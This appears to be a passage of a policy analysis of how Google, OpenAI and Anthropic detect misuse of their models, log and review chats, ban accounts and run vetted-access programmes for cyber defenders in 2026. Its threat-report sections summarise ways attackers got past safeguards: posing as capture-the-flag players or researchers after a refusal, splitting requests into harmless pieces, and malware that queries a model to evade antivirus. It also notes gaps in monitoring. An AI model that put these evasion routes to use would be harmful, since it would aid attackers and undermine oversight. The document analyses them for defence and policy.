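On a popular product, even a very accurate detector would mostly flag honest people, because misusers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people attempting serious misuse. Both numbers are only illustrations. The detector catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

- Misusers flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
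- Honest users flagged: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one in 1,100 flagged accounts belongs to a misuser. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each account, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly a hundred people. Google could afford that, but its staff would read the conversations of a million innocent people to find 900 misusers.

One remedy is to run a second check on the flagged accounts. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it leaves 900 × 0.9 = 810 misusers and 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 honest users. Nearly half of the remaining accounts then belong to misusers, and a small team could review them all.

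The assumption of independence is too generous. The first detector does not pick honest users at random. Most of the people it wrongly flags have probably written something that looks like misuse, such as a security engineer's questions about breaking into computers, and the same text will tend to mislead the second check. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts in the tests by Kramár and colleagues, but 14.1% of harmless cybersecurity questions. If the second check made mistakes at that higher rate, the result would be very different:

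| Checks | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |
| Two, where the second wrongly flags 14.1% of honest users who reach it | 810 | About 141,000 | 0.6% |

Related mistakes have a small benefit. The misusers the first detector catches are probably the more obvious ones, so the second check might confirm more than 90% of them. But the 100 misusers the first detector missed never reach the second check.

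A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per account is also optimistic. Only one of the classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared reached 0.1% on ordinary short prompts, and that rate is per request. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one flag. A developer therefore cannot treat a single flag as evidence against an account.

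It could wait for several flags instead. If mistakes on different requests were independent, about 0.4% of such users would collect five or more in a year, but that is still around 4 million accounts out of a billion. If a security engineer asked 100 questions of the kind that Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of the time, she would collect about seven flags, more than a careful misuser who asked for help only a few times.

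The second check would be more useful if it relied on different evidence from the first. A language model that rereads the same messages will repeat many of the first detector's mistakes, but a record of the engineer's employer and approved purpose could explain her flags. Vetting can make detection more accurate because the developer already knows why some of its most suspicious-looking customers ask what they do. Vetting would not help the security engineers and biologists who have never applied for access.

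### What Google keeps and reviews

A developer can judge an account's history only if it has kept that history. Google's rules on this differ by product. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, covers the Gemini app, and *Abuse monitoring* covers the API and AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models. Google Cloud, which sells AI models to organisations, has its own terms. By November 2026, Google had divided those terms among three groups of models.

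| Product | What Google stores for monitoring | How long | Review by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, default settings | Chats and related activity | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read | A subset of chats, for safety and to improve the service |
| Gemini app, temporary chats or activity setting off | Chats | 72 hours | For safety |
| Gemini API and AI Studio | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | Flagged content |
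| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts, if classifiers find suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Flagged prompts |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Flagged prompts, for some customers |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Flagged prompts |

Gemini app users can have Google keep their chats for three or 36 months instead of 18, or indefinitely. They can also delete chats at any time or turn off "Keep activity", after which Google stores new chats for only 72 hours. These choices protect privacy, but they also let someone misusing the app leave very little history. Google may keep some data for longer to prevent abuse, and may have people review chats for safety even when the setting is off.

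Some privacy protections make it harder to judge whole accounts. Google removes the link to a user's account before it sends chats to outside reviewers, so the reviewers cannot tell whether a worrying chat fits a pattern. When people use Gemini without signing in, Google processes details such as their IP address and browser type but does not associate the data with a Google account. Work and school accounts may have different terms.

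On the Gemini API, Google staff may review a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". This resembles the account-level detection that Shah and colleagues describe, but a project belongs to a developer, whose app may serve thousands of people. A pattern in the project's activity might come from one person misusing the app or from many customers asking unrelated questions. Google can ask the developer about the activity, limit or suspend the project, and, for serious violations, close the account.

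Google Cloud monitors its ordinary Gemini models less closely. Google scans requests automatically but provides for storing prompts only after its classifiers find something suspicious. The harmless-looking requests before the first flag may therefore be missing, and in a decomposition attack those could be most of the evidence. The record also contains only prompts, so investigators may have to guess what the model answered.

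Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from Google's standard online terms, are exempt from this storage by default. An earlier version of the terms, from September 2025, also exempted customers who paid by invoice and let others apply to opt out of the logging. Neither of these exceptions appears in the 2026 rules for Google's ordinary models.

Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of Google's October 2026 model, has stricter logging rules. Google may store both prompts and answers, and it automatically analyses patterns of use with the help of anonymised "shingles" (short overlapping pieces of text). But it keeps the records inside the customer's own cloud environment, and by default its staff cannot review the records of customers with a Master Agreement. For these customers, Google relies on automatic analysis to spot misuse and does without human review, which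 language-model jailbreaks are least likely to fool.

Google applies stricter rules when it sells its competitors' strongest models. It logs every prompt and answer for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Google and the model's maker both run automatic investigations, and Google's staff may read flagged prompts. Customers can avoid logging only if the model's maker offers an exemption and approves the project. Anthropic also requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share data with it for abuse monitoring. As a result, a large company with a Master Agreement could face closer monitoring on Google Cloud when it uses Anthropic's Fable than when it uses Google's own Cyber Permissive model.

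## What do account bans achieve?

Shah and colleagues focus on stopping harmful answers and write little about what should happen to the person who asked for them. Google's later statements and threat reports cover some of this.

### From a flag to a ban

Suppose someone uses the Gemini app to write emails that trick people into revealing their passwords, and a detector flags his account. Google's staff may read the flagged chats to check whether the detector was right. If it was, Google normally warns him and then disables his access to Gemini. Google described this approach, which also applies to its programming tool Antigravity, in a statement on 30 November 2026 quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* Google says that disabling one AI service does not affect the rest of the account, so he would keep his email, photos and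 files.

Developers who use the Gemini API face a different sequence, with penalties that range from limits on a project to closure of the account.

The November statement does not specify how many violations lead to a warning or a ban, or how long a suspension lasts, which leaves a lot to Google's discretion. The appeals it describes are for accounts that Google has locked because it suspects hijacking. Owners can verify their identity by text message and appeal if that fails. But proving ownership doesn't help a user whose chats a reviewer has misread. TechRadar's *'I'm not risking my Gmail account'* describes the appeals process as largely automated and unclear about which rule a user has broken.

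Anthropic similarly says it may warn a user, suspend the account or terminate it. Banned users can log in and submit an appeal form to the company's Safeguards team, and banned subscribers can export their data.

Companies may also report users to the authorities. Google promises in its threat reports to work with law enforcement "when appropriate" but gives no criteria. The clearest count of such reports concerns child abuse, which American law requires companies to report. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Software found 12,614 of these cases by matching uploaded files against known abuse images. No comparable general duty covers users who ask a chatbot for help with hacking or a pathogen, so companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report them.

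### Whom Google has caught

Google publishes its most serious cases through its Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks state-backed hackers, criminals and propagandists. The group's first report on Gemini, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, came out in January 2025. According to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*, more than 40 state-sponsored groups used Gemini, from Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries. IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* lists more than ten Iranian groups, twenty Chinese and nine North Korean. Iranian groups used Gemini most, according to TechTarget.

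These groups used Gemini to research targets, write and fix code, translate text and improve phishing emails. Google concluded that Gemini helped them work faster but gave them no new abilities. Their jailbreaks were basic and relied on publicly available prompts.

Later reports describe individual cases in more detail. The examples below come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports of November 2025 and February 2026, and from Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, which covers the May 2026 report. Security researchers use names such as APT42 for the groups they track. Google uses "assets" to mean the accounts, projects and other resources it disables.

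| Report | Who or what | Use of Gemini | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware | Rewriting its own code to evade antivirus software | Disabled assets |
| November 2025 | TEMP.Zagros, Iran | Research for custom malware | Disabled assets and disrupted the wider campaign |
| November 2025 | UNC1069, North Korea | Researching cryptocurrency wallets and writing lures | Disabled the account |
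| February 2026 | UNC795, China | Research and fixing code, several days a week | Disabled assets |
| February 2026 | APT42, Iran | Finding email addresses, inventing personas, debugging malware | Disabled assets |
| February 2026 | Someone trying to copy Gemini's reasoning | More than 100,000 prompts | Detected the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning |
| May 2026 | PROMPTSPY, Android malware | Interpreting a phone's screen and generating commands | Disabled assets |

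In autumn 2026, the reports began to cover attackers who let AI agents do much of the work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group that broke into an organisation's cloud systems, built an automated attack from a coding chatbot and a set of instructions, and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. A ban would have come too late if a human reviewer had taken a day to look at a flag.

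The November report describes exploit_agent, a system that studied software updates to find the flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on those flaws and launched them without human help. Google found it on an exposed server. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, it connected to several language models, including some that ran locally. Closing the operator's account with one company would have cut off access to only one of them. Google still responded to misuse in much the same way, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, by disabling accounts and projects, strengthening the model's safeguards and sharing intelligence with defenders.

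### What Google learns from a case

A ban removes one user, and the evidence behind it can also improve defences against others. In one case from the November 2025 report, hackers linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused. They then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which players practise hacking, and Gemini helped. They kept using this story to get help with phishing and other attacks.

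Google disabled the group's assets and passed what it learned to Google DeepMind, which strengthened the classifiers and the model. Google says this helps Gemini refuse such requests in future. Google also acknowledges that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. If the changes made Gemini more likely to refuse people who say they are contestants, it would also refuse some students, and Google has not published how often that happens.

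Google has not shown how well the changes work either. The February 2026 report describes another Chinese group, APT31, that posed as a security researcher to get Gemini's help in planning attacks on American targets. Its disguise was similar to the first group's, but the reports do not show whether Gemini answered APT31 as freely. Testing Gemini on disguised requests before and after the changes would measure their effect.

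The November 2025 report also omits how many accounts Google disabled, how much time passed between a group's first misuse and its ban, and how many harmful answers the group received in between. Google cannot count the misusers it missed, either. The report therefore shows that Google catches some skilled attackers, but not what share of them it catches or how soon.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

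OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar case studies. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had already described hackers from the same four countries using language models. By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network can be a handful of accounts or a large operation, so the number does not measure how much misuse OpenAI stopped.

In Anthropic's best-known misuse case, from November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and claimed to be testing a client's defences. Anthropic took ten days to work out the scale of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

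All three companies choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to prefer cases in which they caught the attacker. Their reports are good evidence that account monitoring can expose state hackers, but they can't show how often it fails.

### Delay and evidence

A ban takes away whatever help the account gave a misuser. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, so losing access probably interrupted the group's work, at least until it found another tool. Malware can be easier to disrupt than people. PROMPTFLUX used a single API key, stored in its code, to request new ways to disguise itself from Gemini, and some versions tried to do this every hour. Once Google disabled the key, existing copies could no longer get Gemini's help unless their creator updated them.

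The evidence from a misused account can be more useful than the interruption a ban causes. The group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and the key that encrypted its messages. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign, which a ban alone would not have done.

Investigators also have a reason to wait before banning an account, because they need evidence. If Google had banned TEMP.Zagros at its first suspicious question, it might never have seen the script. Every extra day gives the attacker more answers, though. Watching for a while may be reasonable for phishing, but if the attacker wants help with a biological weapon, the harm from a few more answers could far outweigh the value of more evidence. In that case the laboratory should block the answers at once, even if it leaves the account open for investigation.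 It could, for example, reroute requests to a weaker model.

### Do bans deter?

Account bans do not appear to have stopped APT42. Google reported disabling the group's accounts in November 2025, but APT42 was also among those misusing Gemini in the February 2026 report, and Google disabled its assets again. In November 2026 the group was still using advanced language models, according to ynet's *גוגל*, though the article does not identify them as Gemini. A state employs these hackers to keep attacking, so losing an account is only a minor setback, especially if they can return under a new one.

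Bans may deter ordinary users, but threat reports would not show it, because someone who reads about a ban and decides not to attempt misuse never appears in them. The cases therefore show that bans fail to deter some of the most determined groups, but they provide little evidence about everyone else.

Shah and colleagues point to a stronger deterrent in the American law against splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A man who deposits $27,000 in cash as three payments of $9,000 to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring, even if he earned the money honestly. He can face up to five years in prison.

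Splitting a dangerous question into harmless pieces works in a similar way, so an AI company could forbid users to evade its monitoring. It could then ban someone for jailbreaking without having to prove what he meant to do with the answer. This is a real advantage, because intent is the hardest thing to judge from text. But usage terms lack most of what gives the banking rule its force:

| | Structuring | Evading an AI company's monitoring |
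|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | Congress | The company |
| What the rule protects | A fixed reporting threshold | The company's judgment of what is dangerous |
| Whether the person's identity is known | The bank has checked it | Often only an email address |
| Penalty | Prison, fines and loss of the money | Loss of the account, perhaps a lawsuit |

In June 2026 Google filed a lawsuit that tests what it can do with its terms of service. It accuses a Chinese network of using Gemini to build financial scam websites. Ubergizmo's *Google Gemini AI Exploited In Massive International Cybercrime Scam* (2026) identifies the network as Outsider Enterprise. According to Torres's *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Network That Weaponized Gemini* (2026), members opened Google accounts, accepted the terms and then generated fake sites aimed at hundreds of thousands of people. Google is suing for breach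 of those terms and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

The terms did not deter these defendants, and an American court will struggle to punish people in China. The hacking claim is also uncertain, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover someone who misuses information he was entitled to access. Breaking a website's terms may therefore not violate the Act.

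A ban could strengthen such a claim. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the company Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. By analogy, a user who comes back after a ban has lost permission to use the service at all, which is more serious than breaking its rules. This gives a company a reason to tell banned users plainly that they may not return. Doing so helps only against people the company can identify and a court can reach.

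Congress could go further and make it a crime to evade monitoring of dangerous AI capabilities. The law against splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements shows how such a rule can hurt honest people. Tax investigators used it to seize money from small businesses that had made frequent deposits below $10,000, and in 2017 a Treasury inspector general found that most of the owners in its sample had earned the money legally. An AI law would be riskier for honest people, since researchers who test a model's safeguards use the same jailbreaks as criminals. It would need to cover only a narrow set of capabilities and exempt good-faith research.

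### Bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic publishes totals that Google's threat reports lack. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gave the first of these half-yearly figures, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 edition continued them:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
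| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It doesn't explain either rise. More of the bans may have been mistakes, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse them.

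The number of wrongful bans is probably well above the 42,000 overturned on appeal, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The overturned bans are therefore a poor guide to how many of the others were wrong.

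The totals are also a poor measure of danger. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms, and for being opened from unsupported countries, but it does not publish how many bans fall under each reason. The 11.4 million banned accounts may therefore include many automated sign-ups and very few that belonged to people who meant serious harm.

### Losing a Google account

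A wrongful ban by Google could do far more harm, because the same account may hold twenty years of mail, photos and files. The best-documented case predates Gemini. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and phone number, all of which were with Google. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

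A similar fear spread among Gemini users in late 2026, after a developer called Noah lost access to his account. Google restored it and admitted a mistake, but the company and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, blamed security software that looks for hijacked accounts. According to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026), Noah agreed and thought he had triggered the fraud checks by activating a trial offer on a long-inactive account. His case shows that Google's automatic systems can lock out an honest user, but not that its AI misuse detectors do.

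TechRadar also reports complaints involving AI. Some developers said they had lost access to Gmail and Google Drive after connecting a Gemini subscription to outside programming tools. Other users reported warnings for uploading a photograph of themselves or editing pictures of their own children. These complaints give only the users' side, and Google may have had evidence that the users left out. But Google responded by changing Antigravity's terms so that a violation suspends access only to Antigravity.

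The change greatly reduces the harm of a mistake, but it also weakens the penalty. One Reddit user wrote that he did not care about losing ChatGPT or Claude accounts, because he could make new ones, but would not risk his Gmail. The threat of losing a whole Google account was frightening because it was out of proportion to most violations. The narrower penalty is the better default because many flags on a popular product would be wrong. Google could still close the whole account in the rare cases where investigators have confirmed that someone tried to cause severe harm.

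Fear of bans also affects detection. According to TechRadar, some worried Reddit users planned to switch to throwaway accounts for Gemini. A throwaway account has little history, so it gives detectors less evidence, and a cautious hobbyist who uses one starts to look like a misuser trying to hide.

Sometimes the owner of a misused account is the victim. Criminals steal API keys and resell them, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated cases in 2026 where criminals broke into a company's cloud account to use its AI models. NTN24 reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Suspending such an account stops the thief but may shut down the victim's own products, so Google needs to contact the owner quickly and replace the stolen keys.

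### Sharing information between laboratories

A user banned by one laboratory can move to another unless the laboratories warn each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, announced that they had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities specific to advanced AI. Naming a banned user is much harder than sharing a new jailbreak or a piece of malware, which companies can do safely because neither identifies a customer.

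American privacy law is one obstacle to sharing user information between companies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from voluntarily disclosing their contents, but it lets them give account records, such as names and internet addresses, to private parties. Its exceptions include one that lets a company tell the government about an emergency that threatens someone's life. How the Act applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled, so a careful lawyer would probably advise against sending a user's prompts to a competitor. European data-protection law also requires a legal basis for sharing any personal data.

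Competition law is another, because rivals that agree to refuse the same customer could face a claim of organising a boycott. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from such claims when they share information about cyber threats, if they first remove personal details they know to be unrelated. But the Act lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. It also covers threats to computers, so it would not obviously protect a laboratory that warned another about someone seeking help with a pathogen.

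Banks have a clearer rule in Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets those that register with the government tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A similar provision for AI companies could cover the few capabilities that might cause severe harm.

Sharing names between companies would make wrongful bans worse, however. If Anthropic mistakenly banned a virologist and passed on her name, she might lose access to every leading model at once, without knowing which company had made the mistake. A laboratory that receives a warning should therefore examine the account and decide for itself based on the evidence it finds there.

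## What vetted access do Google and its competitors offer in 2026?

By late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave vetted security specialists help that their public models refuse to give. Google does this through the Fairwind Program, which it opened on 2 September 2026. Fairwind is the closest Google has come to the access restrictions that Shah and colleagues proposed, but it covers only cybersecurity.

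### Who gets into Fairwind

Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced Fairwind as a limited-access programme for Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Flynn is Google's vice president for security and privacy. Google admits three groups first:

- Governments and national cyber authorities, to protect public networks and services.
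- Operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance.
- Large technology platforms, because a flaw fixed in their software protects millions of people who use it.

An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google then runs a background check on the organisation's security history and its "record of ethical operations". Google does not explain what would count against an applicant. For example, it is unclear whether a hospital that was hacked last year would be rejected for its poor security history or accepted because it obviously needs help.

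Partners may use the models for dual-use tasks such as authorised threat simulation (staging an attack with permission), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and malware analysis, but only for defence or academic research. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* reports that Google also forbids partners to create malware. That rule can be hard to apply, since a realistic threat simulation may need a working attack program.

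The organisation may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams (penetration testers look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's consent). Each employee must sign in individually, with a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. The organisation must track which employees use the model and how, and it may not share, redistribute or sell access.

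These rules work best against stolen passwords and casual sharing. They do less to stop a dishonest employee on an approved team, because the employer keeps the usage records and has to notice the problem. Google does not say whether partners must show it those records.

Flynn said there were more than 650 partners. Fewer organisations have the restricted models, because Google DeepMind gives only "a set of" partners access to what it calls Gemini for cyber. It does not publish how many. In October Google said it would admit hundreds more partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

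Partners can run the cyber models inside CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing software flaws. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) describes controls Google added in November that let a customer confine simulated attacks to an isolated virtual machine and require a person to approve commands and file changes. These controls mainly stop an agent from doing damage outside the test, and would not hinder a malicious user who could approve each command himself.

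### From Flash Cyber to Carbon

Before Fairwind, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July 2026, a model built to find and patch software flaws, at first only to governments and trusted partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models*). Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, was the first model Google offered through Fairwind. It scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in C and C++ programs, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE. Google was therefore restricting a model about as good at this task as its rivals' best.

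Both Flash Cyber models were specialised tools, which Google could keep from the public without withholding much else. Argon and Carbon are general models that Google wants to sell to everyone who will pay, so it opened them in two steps:

| Model | Selected defenders | Paying customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days |

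The defenders also got a different version of Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their access as guardrail-free, while Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* refers only to relaxed limits on cybersecurity tasks. The second description fits better with Google Cloud's name for the model, Argon (Cyber Permissive), and with the fact that Google Cloud still analyzes its usage automatically. Google kept this version inside Fairwind after opening ordinary Argon to the public. Fairwind therefore gives defenders a head start of about two weeks and, for those Google approves, fewer refusals for as long as they remain members.

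Google told customers that it would use the two weeks partly to collect feedback from the early testers while it adjusted the guardrails, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. On 13 October, the day Google opened the model to paying customers, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

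Google published no separate model card or safety report when it announced Carbon, and linked instead to the safety report for the Gemini 4 family, according to Diario TI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that the company had "strengthened frontier safeguards", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. But Carbon is better than Argon at security work, and its 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of turning a known flaw into a working attack, was the best result recorded, according to Google. If a classifier misses the same share of harmful requests for both models, each miss on Carbon gives an attacker more capable help. Google would need new tests to show that safeguards good enough for Argon are good enough for Carbon.

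### Who can use the models in December

Most of Google's customers still cannot use either model. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* and Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* give the terms of the wider releases:

| User | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Free Gemini user | No | No |
| Google AI Pro subscriber | Gemini app and AI Mode in Search | No |
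| Google AI Ultra subscriber | Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity | Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity |
| Paying developer or business | Gemini API, AI Studio and Google's business platform | The same |
| Fairwind partner | Cyber Permissive version, if approved | Earlier access, from 28 October for some |

These terms date from October and November but very probably still applied in December, because Google had already published higher prices for both models from the start of that month.

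Paying customers don't need to pass a review, but a subscription is still a weak filter. It leaves a payment record, and an Ultra subscription costs $100 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Someone whose account Google bans would have to pay again to return. That price might deter a teenager, but a criminal gang could easily afford it.

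For everyone outside Fairwind, Google relies on protections around the model. According to thezvi, these combine probes, trained classifiers and prompted language models with simpler tools that search text for fixed patterns, including the YARA rules that security companies use to recognise malware. Google also monitors the model's written reasoning.

It is hard to judge how well this mixture works. Google tested the safeguards for cyberattacks separately from those for chemical and biological weapons, and measured their coverage and their resistance to jailbreaks. But thezvi, who attributes the report's vagueness to trade secrecy, often could not tell what its scores meant. A customer or regulator would struggle to check from the report whether the safeguards make up for the capabilities Google could not rule out.

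### Fairwind against the 2025 proposal

Some of the same people worked on the proposal and the products. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, introduced the proposal to the public in April 2025, and Flynn was among the four who signed that post. Seventeen months later he launched a programme that includes roughly half of what the paper suggested:

| Suggested in 2025 | In Google's published rules for Fairwind |
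|---|---|
| Written policy on which purposes qualify | Partly: a short list of permitted tasks and a ban on making malware |
| Statement of intended use from the applicant | Not mentioned |
| Government identification for users | Not mentioned; partners must give each employee a separate login |
| Searches of terrorist lists and the media | Background check on the organisation, with no list of what Google searches |
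| Review of the applicant's past requests | Not mentioned |
| Technical control that separates vetted users from others | Yes: separate cyber models and a Cyber Permissive version of Argon |
| Monitoring of requests against the declared purpose | Partly: partners track their staff, and Google Cloud analyses patterns of use |
| Penalties for sharing access | Sharing is forbidden, but Google names no penalty |
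| Limits on further training by customers | Not mentioned |
| Release in stages | Yes: selected defenders, then more partners, then paying customers |

Google may do more than it publishes. An account team could easily ask a hospital what it wants the model for, and a contract could set penalties. But without a declared purpose on file, Google could compare a partner's requests only with the general list of permitted tasks. It would then judge a bank's penetration testers and a power company's incident responders by the same list, even though their normal requests are quite different.

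The largest departure from the paper is that Google vets organisations and leaves individuals to their employers. This saves Google a great deal of work. An employer has usually checked its staff already, knows which of them belong on the security team, and can dismiss someone who abuses the model. Six hundred and fifty background checks are also manageable for a company of Google's size, whereas checking every member of every team might mean tens of thousands. (Checking the users of a consumer product would be larger again, by several orders of magnitude.)

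This arrangement leaves Google knowing little about the individual user and exposed to a partner's careless hiring. Chan and colleagues' warning about insiders applies especially here, because the partner does the checks and Google does not say that it inspects them.

Google's rules also leave out biology, so Fairwind does not help the honest researchers whom Google's safeguards against biological misuse must sometimes block. According to Engadget, Google is giving 10,000 scientists six months of free access to Carbon, but as announced the offer only lowers the price, and neither Engadget nor Business Today mentions fewer biology refusals for participants. In biology, Google has so far built the restrictions without the vetted access that Shah and colleagues wanted alongside them.

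### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI lets individuals apply for vetted access. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to cover a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a smaller, invitation-only group. OpenAI still forbade all users to steal data, make or spread malware, or test systems without permission. In April it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it gave users in the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned to refuse less security work. By the autumn, vetted organisations could also apply for GPT-6 Cyber.

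Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Google was one of the 11, so it joined a rival's defenders-first programme before opening its own. Later that month Anthropic added a Cyber Verification Program, which invited security professionals to apply for fewer restrictions on a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.7. In June it replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5.

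OpenAI also announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April and offered it first to qualified business customers in the United States. Anthropic planned a version of Mythos 5 for approved biologists.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What approval unlocks | Number admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms, security partners | The organisation's security history and ethical record | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Argon (Cyber Permissive), early access to Carbon | More than 650 partners, of whom only some get the cyber models |
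| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individual defenders and company teams | Identity of individuals; companies apply through OpenAI staff | Fewer refusals; specialised cyber models for the highest tier | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as planned in April |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind (biology) | Qualified businesses, at first in the United States | Research purpose, oversight and security | A model for life-science research | No figure at launch |
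| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Organisations that maintain critical software | Anthropic chose the members | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations at launch |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Vetted cyber defenders; approved biologists planned | Approval by Anthropic | Safeguards lifted for the approved subject | No figure at launch |

The numbers are not comparable, because an organisation may have one user or five hundred, but they reflect different ideas of who is trustworthy. OpenAI has mostly relied on identity, which lets in many more people. Anthropic began by choosing organisations whose software many people depend on, and Google started from a similar list and made it about ten times longer.

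The three applicants from the earlier example would fare differently at each company. The hospital's security team belongs to one of Google's priority groups and could also apply to OpenAI as a team. Fairwind's rules leave unclear whether the team may test the hospital's infusion pumps, because they require authorisation for a threat simulation but do not specify who must give it. The virology professor would get nothing from Google. Anthropic's planned version for biologists suits her best, while OpenAI's launch terms favoured companies over university groups.

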